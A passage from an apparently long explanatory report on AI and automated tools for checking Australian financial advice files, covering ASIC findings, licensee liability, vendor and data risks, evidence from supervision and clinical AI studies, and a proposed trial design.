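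Reviewing 11,000 files by hand at 2 to 6 hours each would take 22,000 to 66,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 13 to 40 people for a year. Cullen didn't say how many reviewers WT Financial has or how long each file takes them, so the saving is unknown.

The 7,000 improvements are harder to interpret. Reviewers changed nearly two-thirds of the files if each improvement was in a different file, but the share could be far lower if some files needed five changes. An improvement might be a new recommendation or the addition of a missing disclosure, and Cullen gave no breakdown. An outside reviewer reading a random sample of the files that passed would be a better test.

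Such a test matters because checks before delivery have a poor record. In REP 824, most of the pre-vetted files still failed, and in 13 of them ASIC also had significant concerns about client harm. The figures cover pre-vetting of any kind, so they don't show how well AI would do.

Even with a good check before delivery, a licensee still needs audits afterwards. Without them, it could not detect an adviser who edits an SoA after it passes the check.

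### Choosing which files to review

Iress's Lumen, which was monitoring more than 2,000 advisers at the time of ASIC's 2019 symposium, is an example of the second use. It uses each adviser's overall risk record, so a licensee might return one adviser's SoA for correction because a fee comparison is missing, but investigate another adviser who had made the same mistake several times. Frith and Stafford's slides don't compare the files Lumen picked with a random sample, so they don't show how much it improved the selection of files.

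A few advisers can account for the most serious problems, as in REP 824, so firms have good reason to look at the adviser as well as the document. ASIC encourages licensees to combine several risk indicators to find the advisers who need closer supervision.

Suppose a licensee has 20 advisers with 50 files each, and 100 of the 1,000 files are seriously deficient. If two advisers account for 60 of the deficient files, a reviewer who reads 25 files from each of them will find about 30 deficient ones. A random sample of 50 from the whole firm would contain about five. The licensee could target the same two advisers without text analysis if complaints or past audits had already identified them. A program that checks every file is more useful for finding an adviser nobody suspected.

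It isn't clear whether advice firms still use Lumen or any of the other tools from the 2019 symposium.

### Searching old files

When a licensee finds one badly advised client, it has to ask whether the adviser also gave other clients bad advice of the same kind. After REP 824, ASIC asked licensees to review the SMSF advice it had serious concerns about and to compensate clients where required. ASIC didn't say whether any of them used software to do this.

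When ASIC cancelled the licence of MWL Financial Services in August 2025, it found that the firm had recommended the Shield fund to more than 750 clients. Reading 750 SoAs by hand would take 1,500 to 4,500 hours.

In an afternoon, a program could find most of the SoAs that name a particular fund. But at 90% recall it would miss 75 of 750 clients, which is too many when each may have lost retirement savings. The licensee can find most of those clients by comparing the results with the investment platform's records, which show who held the fund even if it has a different name in the SoA.

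The licensee then has to decide whether each client received deficient advice and what it cost them. An LLM could help identify deficient advice by comparing the recommendation with the fact-find. The cost depends on what the client invested and what the money would otherwise have earned, and the advice file usually doesn't contain that information.

### How many firms do this?

AI is common in advice firms, but nobody seems to have counted how many use it to check advice. The most recent figures come from a May 2026 survey by intelliflo, which sells technology to advisers. *AI use outpaces oversight as 90% of advisers question efficiency* (Martin, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Australian advice firms used AI and fewer than half had formal policies on it. If both figures are right, more than 30% of firms use AI without a formal policy.

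The most common use was writing file notes, followed by generating advice documents and engaging with clients. Compliance checking isn't among these three, so we can learn little about it from the 80% figure. Advisers most wanted to automate taking on new clients and preparing advice documents. Almost half of the respondents said a lack of adviser capacity was the biggest obstacle to gaining clients, which helps explain these priorities. Advisers can see more clients if they draft faster, but better checking may only give them more corrections to make. Faster drafting could also soon leave reviewers with more documents to check.

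ASIC's *Beware the gap* (REP 798, 2024) examined 624 uses of AI at 23 licensees in banking, credit, insurance and financial advice, as of December 2023. ASIC chose licensees it thought likely to use AI, so they don't represent the industry. Even so, 11 of the 23 reported fewer than six uses each, and two of those had none.

ASIC's list of the main uses of AI includes analysing call transcripts to check how staff treated customers and finding anomalies to direct internal audits, but not reading advice files. Some licensees may still have used AI to read them, since the review covered only uses that affected consumers and left out back-office functions. The data is also three years old. At that time, generative AI made up 5% of the uses in operation but 22% of those in development.

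ASIC later commissioned a broader review of financial technology, *Innovation in Financial Technology and RegTech* (Bu and Putnins, 2026). Bu and Putnins found that Australian regtech was concentrated in preventing money laundering, monitoring transactions and reporting to regulators. Some firms were trying generative AI on compliance documents, mostly internally and with caution. They used published sources and gave no figure for advice firms.

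### Who is liable when the tool is wrong?

The best interests duty applies to the adviser even when a program has approved the advice. Section 961L of the Corporations Act separately requires the licensee to take reasonable steps to ensure that its advisers comply. ASIC said after the 2019 symposium that advice providers and licensees are still responsible for the outcomes of these tools. In REP 798, it added that licensees remain responsible for functions they outsource.

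In the intelliflo survey, more than half of advisers said the advice business is ultimately responsible for errors by AI tools, but a large minority gave some other answer.

Bu and Putnins nevertheless call liability an unresolved question that may keep generative AI out of important compliance decisions. They suggest that ASIC give more specific guidance on how duties such as the best interests duty apply to decisions made with AI. This doesn't really conflict with ASIC's position. A client who receives bad advice can hold the licensee to account whether or not a program approved it. It is less clear how much checking by software counts as "reasonable steps", and how much of the loss the licensee can recover from the software's supplier, which depends mainly on their contract.

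Individuals can face penalties too. In August 2025, ASIC banned MWL's compliance manager, Robert Tohill, for five years after finding, among other failings, that he had approved misleading advice documents. ASIC's summary doesn't mention AI, but a manager who signs off an SoA because a tool rated it green has still approved it.

Bu and Putnins identify the Senior Managers and Certification Regime as the main source of accountability for AI in the United Kingdom. The regime makes named executives answerable for their part of a firm, including the systems used there. These executives would also need enough information to question a checking tool's output, as the FCA's Mills Review says of human reviewers.

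### What should a licensee be able to show?

ASIC and the law firms that advise licensees have described how to control AI well. Their examples mostly don't mention advice files but apply to these quite directly.

A licensee first needs to know that the tool works. One licensee in ASIC's review used an AI model to score the risk that borrowers would default. About ten months after the model went live, an internal report called it a "black box" that nobody could explain, developed with "limited understanding" of the supplier's platform. The licensee kept using it for several more months. Before relying on a checking tool, an advice firm could test it on files that its own reviewers have already judged.

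Firms need to test a tool more than once, because suppliers change their products. ASIC describes a second lender whose supplier recalibrated its credit scores. The lender noted that "time did not allow for thorough testing" and kept no record of the effect. A third lender noticed unexpected scores during its weekly monitoring, found the cause and checked whether any customers had been harmed. The supplier of an LLM-based checking tool may replace the underlying model several times a year, so a licensee should keep a fixed set of test files and rerun them after each change.

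ASIC also criticised a licensee that responded to unexpected results by adjusting its model's thresholds until the output fell within its risk appetite, without investigating the cause. The same adjustment would be tempting with a file-checking tool. If the tool rated 180 of 1,000 files red and the firm could review only 50, raising the threshold for red would eliminate the backlog but leave some deficient files unflagged.

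For each warning the tool raises about an SoA, the licensee should have a record of the versions of the tool and checklist used, the evidence the tool quoted, the reviewer's decision and the reason for it. Without the reason, nobody can later tell whether a reviewer who dismissed a warning had checked it carefully or just clicked past it.

Most licensees told ASIC that a person was involved in most of their models, but the degree of involvement varied widely. In some cases a person made every decision using the model's output. In others, people saw only the exceptions or just tested the model from time to time. All three arrangements could be reasonable for an advice tool that looks for missing documents. But if the tool assesses something like whether insurance suits the client, only testing it from time to time would leave the decision to the program.

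#### Suppliers

Small advice firms will probably buy these tools instead of building them. Outside suppliers had developed the models for 30% of the uses in REP 798, and four licensees relied on them for all their models. One licensee couldn't identify the technique behind all of its models. It told ASIC that suppliers were "hesitant to provide details beyond standard marketing literature" because they wanted to protect their intellectual property.

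A stricter licensee required proof that a supplier's model had been independently validated, then validated it itself. It also required performance results, notice of changes and plans for service failures. Hall & Wilcox's *How regulation is catching up with AI for AFS licensees* likewise recommends contracts that let a licensee monitor its suppliers' models. A small firm may lack the bargaining power to get all of this, but it can still test the tool on its own files before signing.

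In a letter of 30 April 2026, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and superannuation trustees, criticised large institutions for an "overreliance on vendor presentations and summaries", according to Mallesons' *ASIC and APRA issue call to action on artificial intelligence* (2026). APRA also expects human involvement in high-risk decisions and a workable fallback if an AI system fails. APRA does not supervise most advice licensees, but a firm that chose a checking tool based on a demonstration would deserve the same criticism.

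#### Client data

If a checking tool reads whole client files, a supplier that serves many licensees may hold health, income and family details about thousands of people.

Courts have found that two licensees, FIIG and the advice firm RI Advice, breached their general obligations in cases about cyber security. Both firms had admitted liability. Mallesons reports that on 8 May 2026 ASIC told all licensees to strengthen their defences urgently because of the threat from new AI models. ASIC's suggestions included managing the risks from third parties.

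Many advice licensees manage such risks poorly. In October 2025, ASIC completed a review of ten licensees whose advisers used offshore providers, mainly for administration and help with preparing advice. Most lacked adequate arrangements for choosing and monitoring these providers, and left the job to the advisers. An adviser who uploads client files to an AI tool without the licensee's knowledge creates the same problem. Hall & Wilcox therefore advise licensees to list all the AI they use, including features built into software they already have.

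It is less clear what firms should tell clients. An insurer in REP 798 sent claims documents, including sensitive personal information, to another company's AI system for indexing. The insurer stated in its privacy policy that it shared data with third parties, and the data stayed in Australia. It recognised that customers might be concerned about AI reading their documents, but decided not to tell them about it, and didn't tell them whether they could opt out. ASIC didn't say that this was unlawful, but warned that the insurer could lose its customers' trust. Clients who have told an adviser about an illness or a divorce might well lose trust for the same reason.

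### Is it safer not to look?

A tool that reads every file will find breaches the licensee would otherwise have missed. Australian licensees must report certain breaches to ASIC, generally within 30 days. The period starts when the licensee first knows that there are reasonable grounds to believe a reportable breach has happened, or is reckless about whether such grounds exist.

A tool's warning doesn't necessarily amount to reasonable grounds. One unread warning is weak evidence if only 16% of the tool's warnings are right, as in the earlier example of a careful licensee with few bad files. A warning is much harder to dismiss if 96% are right, or if it quotes a passage that plainly contradicts the fact-find.

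A large number of unread warnings is a bigger problem. Suppose a licensee has 180 warnings waiting, and its own tests show that half of its tool's warnings are right. It doesn't know which files are deficient, but it has good reason to believe that about 90 are. One reviewer working 150 hours a month would need two to seven months to read all 180 warnings. A licensee that left them unread could struggle to argue that it wasn't reckless.

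In its case against Interprac, ASIC now cites the poor scores from Fourth Line's automated reports as part of its argument that the licensee knew of problems and did too little. Separately, in October 2025, ASIC banned Brendan Rodwell, a former director of Crown Wealth Group, for two years. It found that he had failed to make sure the licensee reported an adviser firm's misconduct over fees within 30 days, and to oversee compensation for the clients.

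For any one file, a licensee that flags a breach and ignores it is probably in a worse position than one that never looked. But not looking is no defence for the firm as a whole, because section 961L requires it to supervise its advisers. ASIC also alleges that Interprac failed to do things such as read the funds' disclosure statements. In its September 2026 update, ASIC tells licensees to supervise the quality of advice, identify deficiencies and compensate clients when they detect non-compliant advice. A firm that doesn't look for breaches can't do any of this, and its clients keep losing money in the meantime.

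Switching a tool off after seeing the first results could look worst of all, because the firm would know roughly what problems it was choosing not to find. A licensee can avoid this by starting with only as many files as its reviewers can handle, dealing with the most serious warnings first, and recording why it dismissed the others.

Cullen said that WT Financial's system speeds up bringing in practices the company acquires. If a buyer runs old files through such a tool, it may find breaches from when the advisers worked under a different licensee. ASIC reminds licensees that they must also report certain breaches by other licensees and send those licensees a copy of the report. The buyer could therefore end up reporting the firm that sold it the business.

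The standard for "reasonable steps" may also rise. Firms have been able to justify reading fewer than 5% of their SoAs because each one takes hours. That argument gets weaker if a reliable tool can read all of them cheaply. Mallesons raises a similar question about whether regulators will expect firms to use AI to prevent scams. ASIC's September update doesn't require licensees to use software to check advice, and such a requirement would be hard to justify until someone had shown that the tools were accurate on real client files.

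## Do the tools improve compliance or leave consumers better off?

Automated review helps clients only if the firm checks more files than before and finds more of the faults in them, and someone then corrects those faults, preferably before the client acts on the advice. Advisers may also learn from the corrections and write better advice next time. If all this works, clients should lose less money.

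| Step | Best evidence from advice tools | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| More files checked | IBM's system took 143 seconds per SoA, and WT Financial put more than 11,000 files through its system in a year | How much reviewers' time the tools save |
| More faults found | SRAuditor usually matched experts on narrow questions | How often a tool agrees with reviewers about a whole client file |
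| Faults corrected | WT Financial counted more than 7,000 improvements | How many of them changed the recommendation |
| Advisers change their conduct | None | Whether advisers' first drafts get better |
| Clients lose less money | None | Whether losses, complaints or compensation fall |

If a later step in the review process is weak, most of what the tool finds may not benefit clients. Suppose 100 of a licensee's files are seriously deficient and the tool flags 90 of them. Reviewers agree with 70% of those warnings, advisers fix the substance of the advice in 60% of the confirmed cases, and half of those fixes change what the client does. The tool then helps about 19 of the 100 clients. A perfect tool that flagged all 100 files would help only two more. If advisers instead fixed every fault that reviewers confirmed, about 13 more clients would benefit. In the Interprac case, the process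 allegedly failed at this step, after the software had given its warnings.

No published study appears to have measured complaints, compensation or the quality of advice before and after a firm started using an automated review tool. After its 2019 trials, ASIC suggested that regtech could reduce compliance costs and help the advice industry regain consumers' confidence, but it measured neither.

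A simple before-and-after comparison could easily mislead. Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar (2019), in *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?*, followed about 90,000 people who worked for US investment advisory firms. The share who received a complaint fell from 1.69% in 2009 to 0.68% in 2014, probably partly because the financial crisis had ended. A typical firm that bought a checking tool in 2009 could have credited the tool with a 60% fall in complaints that would have happened anyway.

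A better study compares firms that changed with similar firms that didn't. Several studies of this kind address related questions, but none tested a program that reads financial advice.

### When advisers get less supervision

Checking can change advisers' conduct only if advisers care whether anyone is watching. Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar tested this using a change in American law. In 2012, the Dodd-Frank Act moved supervision of advisory firms managing US$25 million to US$100 million from the SEC to state regulators, without changing the advisers' legal duties.

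The researchers compared 2,089 firms that moved with 4,683 that stayed with the SEC. They subtracted the change in complaints at the firms that stayed from the change at the firms that moved, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as the end of the crisis. Each year, the share of people with a complaint at the firms that moved was 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher than if they had stayed, an increase of 30% to 40% relative to the average rate of 1.07%.

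Complaints rose most in states where regulators had the fewest resources. They also rose more among advisers who were far from the regulator's office, had past complaints, or served less sophisticated clients. This pattern fits advisers behaving worse because they expected less scrutiny better than it fits clients complaining more because state regulators were more approachable or better at uncovering problems.

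The size of the effect is less certain, because the change also altered the SEC's workload and may have affected the firms that stayed. The effect also reflects everything a regulator does, including inspections and penalties. An SoA checker might have a similar effect if advisers believe someone will act on its warnings, and probably a much smaller one if they don't.

Advisers' incentives also affect their conduct. Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar cite research by Clifford and Gerken, which found that complaints fell by 0.29 percentage points at firms that let brokers "own" their client relationships. That is about as much as the weaker supervision had raised them. A licensee that buys a checking tool but keeps paying advisers to sell its own products may be leaving the larger problem in place.

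### When software tells supervisors whom to contact

Brazil's central bank has used software to monitor lenders since late 2010. The program compares each lender's figures with its past figures, its other reports, and the figures of similar lenders. If something looks wrong, an analyst passes the alert to supervisors, who may respond with anything from an email to a visit.

Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik (2025), in *The disciplining effect of bank supervision*, studied 1,285 lenders. Supervisors had contacted 204 of them about such an alert. After the contact, these lenders' reported problem loans rose by about 20% compared with other lenders', and so did the money they set aside for losses. The contacted lenders also downgraded their riskiest borrowers, which brought their ratings closer to those other banks gave the same borrowers. The loans themselves probably hadn't got worse, and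 it seems that the lenders had been understating the risk before supervisors contacted them.

They also changed their later decisions, cutting credit by 3% to 5% for borrowers who were behind on payments, relative to other borrowers, without reducing their lending overall. This is some of the best evidence that an alert can improve conduct as well as paperwork.

However, the effect came from the software and the supervisors together, and Degryse and colleagues had no group of lenders that received only an automatic alert. Lenders responded mainly when experienced supervisors handled the case, and more strongly when the concern was a breach of the rules than when it was an inconsistency in the figures. For an advice firm, this suggests that a warning will have more effect if an experienced reviewer discusses it with the adviser than if it just appears on the adviser's screen.

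The changes in the lenders' accounts also faded after 15 to 18 months. An adviser who gets one bad rating and a reprimand may likewise return to old habits, so a licensee shouldn't judge a tool on its first few months.

Lenders report figures in a standard form, which makes them much easier to check than an SoA. The central bank also didn't pick lenders at random. The ones it contacted tended to be larger and less profitable, although the results were similar when the researchers compared these lenders only with others like them.

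### When firms have to buy better systems

Licensees would run most advice-checking tools themselves, so evidence about firms' own technology is more relevant in one respect. That evidence comes from US broker-dealers, which trade securities for their customers and themselves. In 2014, the SEC began requiring broker-dealers that hold customers' assets to report on their internal controls. The requirement covered only about 5% of broker-dealers, because the others pass customers' assets to another firm.

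In *RegTech*, Charoenwong, Kowaleski and colleagues compared the two groups using data on 3,086 firms from 2010 to 2017. The affected firms bought more servers, and many installed software that combines a company's financial, staff and operating records. Some then added tools for managing customer communications, which the new systems made easier to run.

The probability of receiving any complaint in a year fell by 4.4 percentage points more at affected firms than at other firms, and the probability of misconduct reported by a customer fell by 3.6 points more. The proportional falls were probably smaller than a comparison with the averages for all firms, 9.9% and 7.5%, would suggest. The affected firms were much larger than average, and a firm with thousands of staff is more likely to get at least one complaint, so their complaint rates were probably higher to begin with.

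The SEC's new requirement covered capital and the custody of assets, but customers of broker-dealers mostly complain about other things, such as unsuitable recommendations and misrepresentation. Charoenwong and colleagues think complaints fell because better records helped managers monitor their staff. Extra attention from regulators or auditors could also explain the drop. The researchers found little sign of either but couldn't rule them out.

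Complaints that used words such as "fraud", "forge", "stole" or "unauthorized", about 10% of the total, were however as common as before. Better systems may therefore do more to prevent carelessness and poor service than deliberate wrongdoing. If the same is true of advice tools, they would help a client whose adviser overlooks an insurance policy more than one whose adviser is hiding a payment.

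The study supports the idea that customers have less reason to complain when firms have better information about their staff. It can't show that using a document checker to read statements of advice would have the same effect, because the firms replaced much of their back office and nobody tested a document checker separately.

### A closer test, from medicine

The nearest match to checking an SoA before delivery is AI Consult, a tool at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. It uses an LLM to check a clinician's notes, diagnosis and treatment plan during the visit, and shows a green, yellow or red light. The clinician must read a red warning before continuing but can then ignore it.

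*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians read a selection of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. The clinicians also seem to have learned from it, since the share of visits in which their work initially drew a red light fell from 45% to 35% during the study.

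Nobody has measured this sort of change in conduct among financial advisers. Both the tool and the physicians judged the written record, so some of the improvement could be in the notes rather than the care. When the clinics called patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the tool's group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers included staff of Penda and of OpenAI, which made the model.

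*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a later, stricter trial of LLM assistance in Kenya. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the LLM and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the LLM group and 2.0% in the other. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that the LLM reduced the odds of failure by 23%, but the plausible range ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The trial therefore didn't show that patients benefited, but the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that clinicians' notes and recommendations improved.

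The same could happen with advice. Most patients at a primary care clinic recover whether or not the clinician makes a mistake, and many clients with a deficient SoA suffer no obvious harm. A tool can therefore remove many mistakes without a visible effect on people's health or savings. The damage from bad advice may also take years to appear, long after a 14-day trial would have ended.

### What the checking costs

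#### False alarms

Penda's experience suggests how false alarms affect the people who receive them. In early tests, AI Consult showed too many red lights for gaps in the patient's history. The gaps were real, but clinicians would have had to change their note-taking drastically to fill them all. Penda made the tool more lenient because clinicians may ignore alerts when they see too many. It had already learned that good feedback isn't enough, because clinicians used an earlier version in only about 60% of visits and often didn't act on its advice when it was right.

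An advice firm would face the same choice between missing faults and annoying its advisers. The burden of false alarms also depends on how quickly a reviewer can dismiss them. In the earlier example of 1,000 files, the tool raised 90 false alarms. Dismissing them would take 45 hours a year if each warning quoted its evidence and took half an hour to reject, but 180 to 540 hours if the reviewer had to read the whole file each time.

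#### Small firms

The broker-dealers' new systems were expensive, especially for small firms. Charoenwong and colleagues found that IT budgets rose by 24% on average, with a 29% rise at the smallest 90% of firms and a statistically insignificant 4% rise at the largest 10%. Average profits fell by about a third, and small firms bore most of the loss.

Small firms spent more than ten times as much on extra IT as they saved in damages from complaints, so a small firm might not buy such systems unless it had to. The systems may still have been worthwhile for society, because this comparison leaves out harm to the firm's reputation and the losses of customers who never complained.

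The industry also became more concentrated. In 2014, large firms that already had good technology roughly doubled their rate of acquisitions, and the number of firms holding customers' assets fell.

An SoA checker should be much cheaper than a new back office, and a supplier can charge by the document. But every licensee has to test the tool, negotiate a contract and train reviewers. If this costs A$30,000 a year, a licensee with 20 advisers who each write 50 SoAs a year pays A$30 per SoA, while one with two such advisers pays A$300. A regulator could reduce the gap by publishing a set of test files with reviewers' verdicts, so that small licensees wouldn't each have to make their own.

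#### The price of advice

There seems to be no direct evidence on whether checking tools raise or lower the price of advice. The broker-dealer results cover profits, not the fees customers paid. Lower profits suggest that firms absorbed at least some of the cost at first, but a more concentrated industry might charge more later.

A licensee that already reads every SoA before delivery could save money with a good tool and might pass some of the savings on to clients. One that reads 5% of them would probably spend more, because the tool would create work that nobody had been doing. Part of that work would be finding and correcting bad advice, which is the purpose of the review.

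Some clients could also lose access to advice. In Brazil, firms that had fallen behind on their loans couldn't fully replace the credit the lenders withdrew, and their employment and revenue fell by about 1%. An adviser may similarly avoid clients with complicated debts or poor health if their files keep getting red ratings. The licensee's ratings would then improve while those clients went without advice.

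### A trial that could answer the question

The most direct test would be to randomly choose which advisers' SoAs go through a tool before delivery. Assigning whole practices would be better than assigning individual advisers, because colleagues share templates and support staff. In Brazil, lenders that supervisors hadn't contacted reported about 12% more problem loans after the supervisors contacted another lender in the same municipality. If advisers influence each other similarly, the comparison group would improve too, and the tool would look less useful than it was.

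The trial should have three groups. One would keep the licensee's usual checks. Another would use the tool, with a reviewer to follow up its warnings. The third would get the same number of extra reviewer hours but no tool. The third group is needed to tell whether the tool helps more than extra reviewer time alone.

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Quality of the advice | Independent reviewers judge a random sample of final client files without knowing which group they came from |
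| Advisers' conduct | The same reviewers compare first drafts from the start and end of the trial |
| Clients' money | Fees, premiums and lost insurance, compared with keeping the old product; investment losses after several years |
| Complaints and compensation | Records from the licensee and AFCA |
| Costs | Reviewers' hours, delays, the price of advice and the number of clients turned away |

Fees, premiums and lost insurance are better early measures than investment returns, because a rising market can make bad advice look good for years. The trial should run for at least two years, in case the effect on advisers fades as it did among Brazilian lenders.

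Reviewers who see only the file would still miss anything the adviser left out. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan and could revise it after an LLM commented on it. Physicians at the clinics examined the same patients, then assessed the plans without knowing which ones the LLM had influenced. Laboratory tests provided another check. In an advice trial, an independent adviser could interview some of the clients, look at statements from their old funds, and then judge both the first draft and the final SoA. If the final versions passed the tool's checks but the independent adviser thought them no better than the drafts, advisers would have learned to pass the checks without improving their advice.

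Such a trial would be large but manageable. For the usual standard, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, the number of files needed in each group is roughly

files = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of seriously deficient files without and with the tool. If the tool cuts the share from 10% to 5%, each group needs about 430 files. One adviser's files tend to have the same faults, so they provide less information than files from different advisers. With ten files from each adviser and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the number rises to about 820. Three groups would then need about 250 advisers and 2,500 files, which would take 5,000 to 15,000 hours to review once.

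Complaints are too rare to be the trial's main outcome. At the American rate of 1.07% a year, the trial would need about 13,700 advisers in each group for a year to detect a 30% fall. It could still record complaints, but finding no change would be very weak evidence that the tools don't affect them.

The researchers should also follow advisers who leave, because clients are no safer if a tool only drives bad advisers to licensees that don't use one. Egan, Matvos and Seru found that 44% of US brokers who lost their jobs over misconduct had another job in the industry within a year.

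A licensee that already plans to introduce a tool could run a cheaper version by choosing at random which practices get it first. The comparison would end once every practice had the tool, which is probably too soon to measure clients' losses but long enough to see whether the advice improved. WT Financial uses its system to integrate the practices it acquires, so it could start with its next few acquisitions, though it would need many more to get reliable results.
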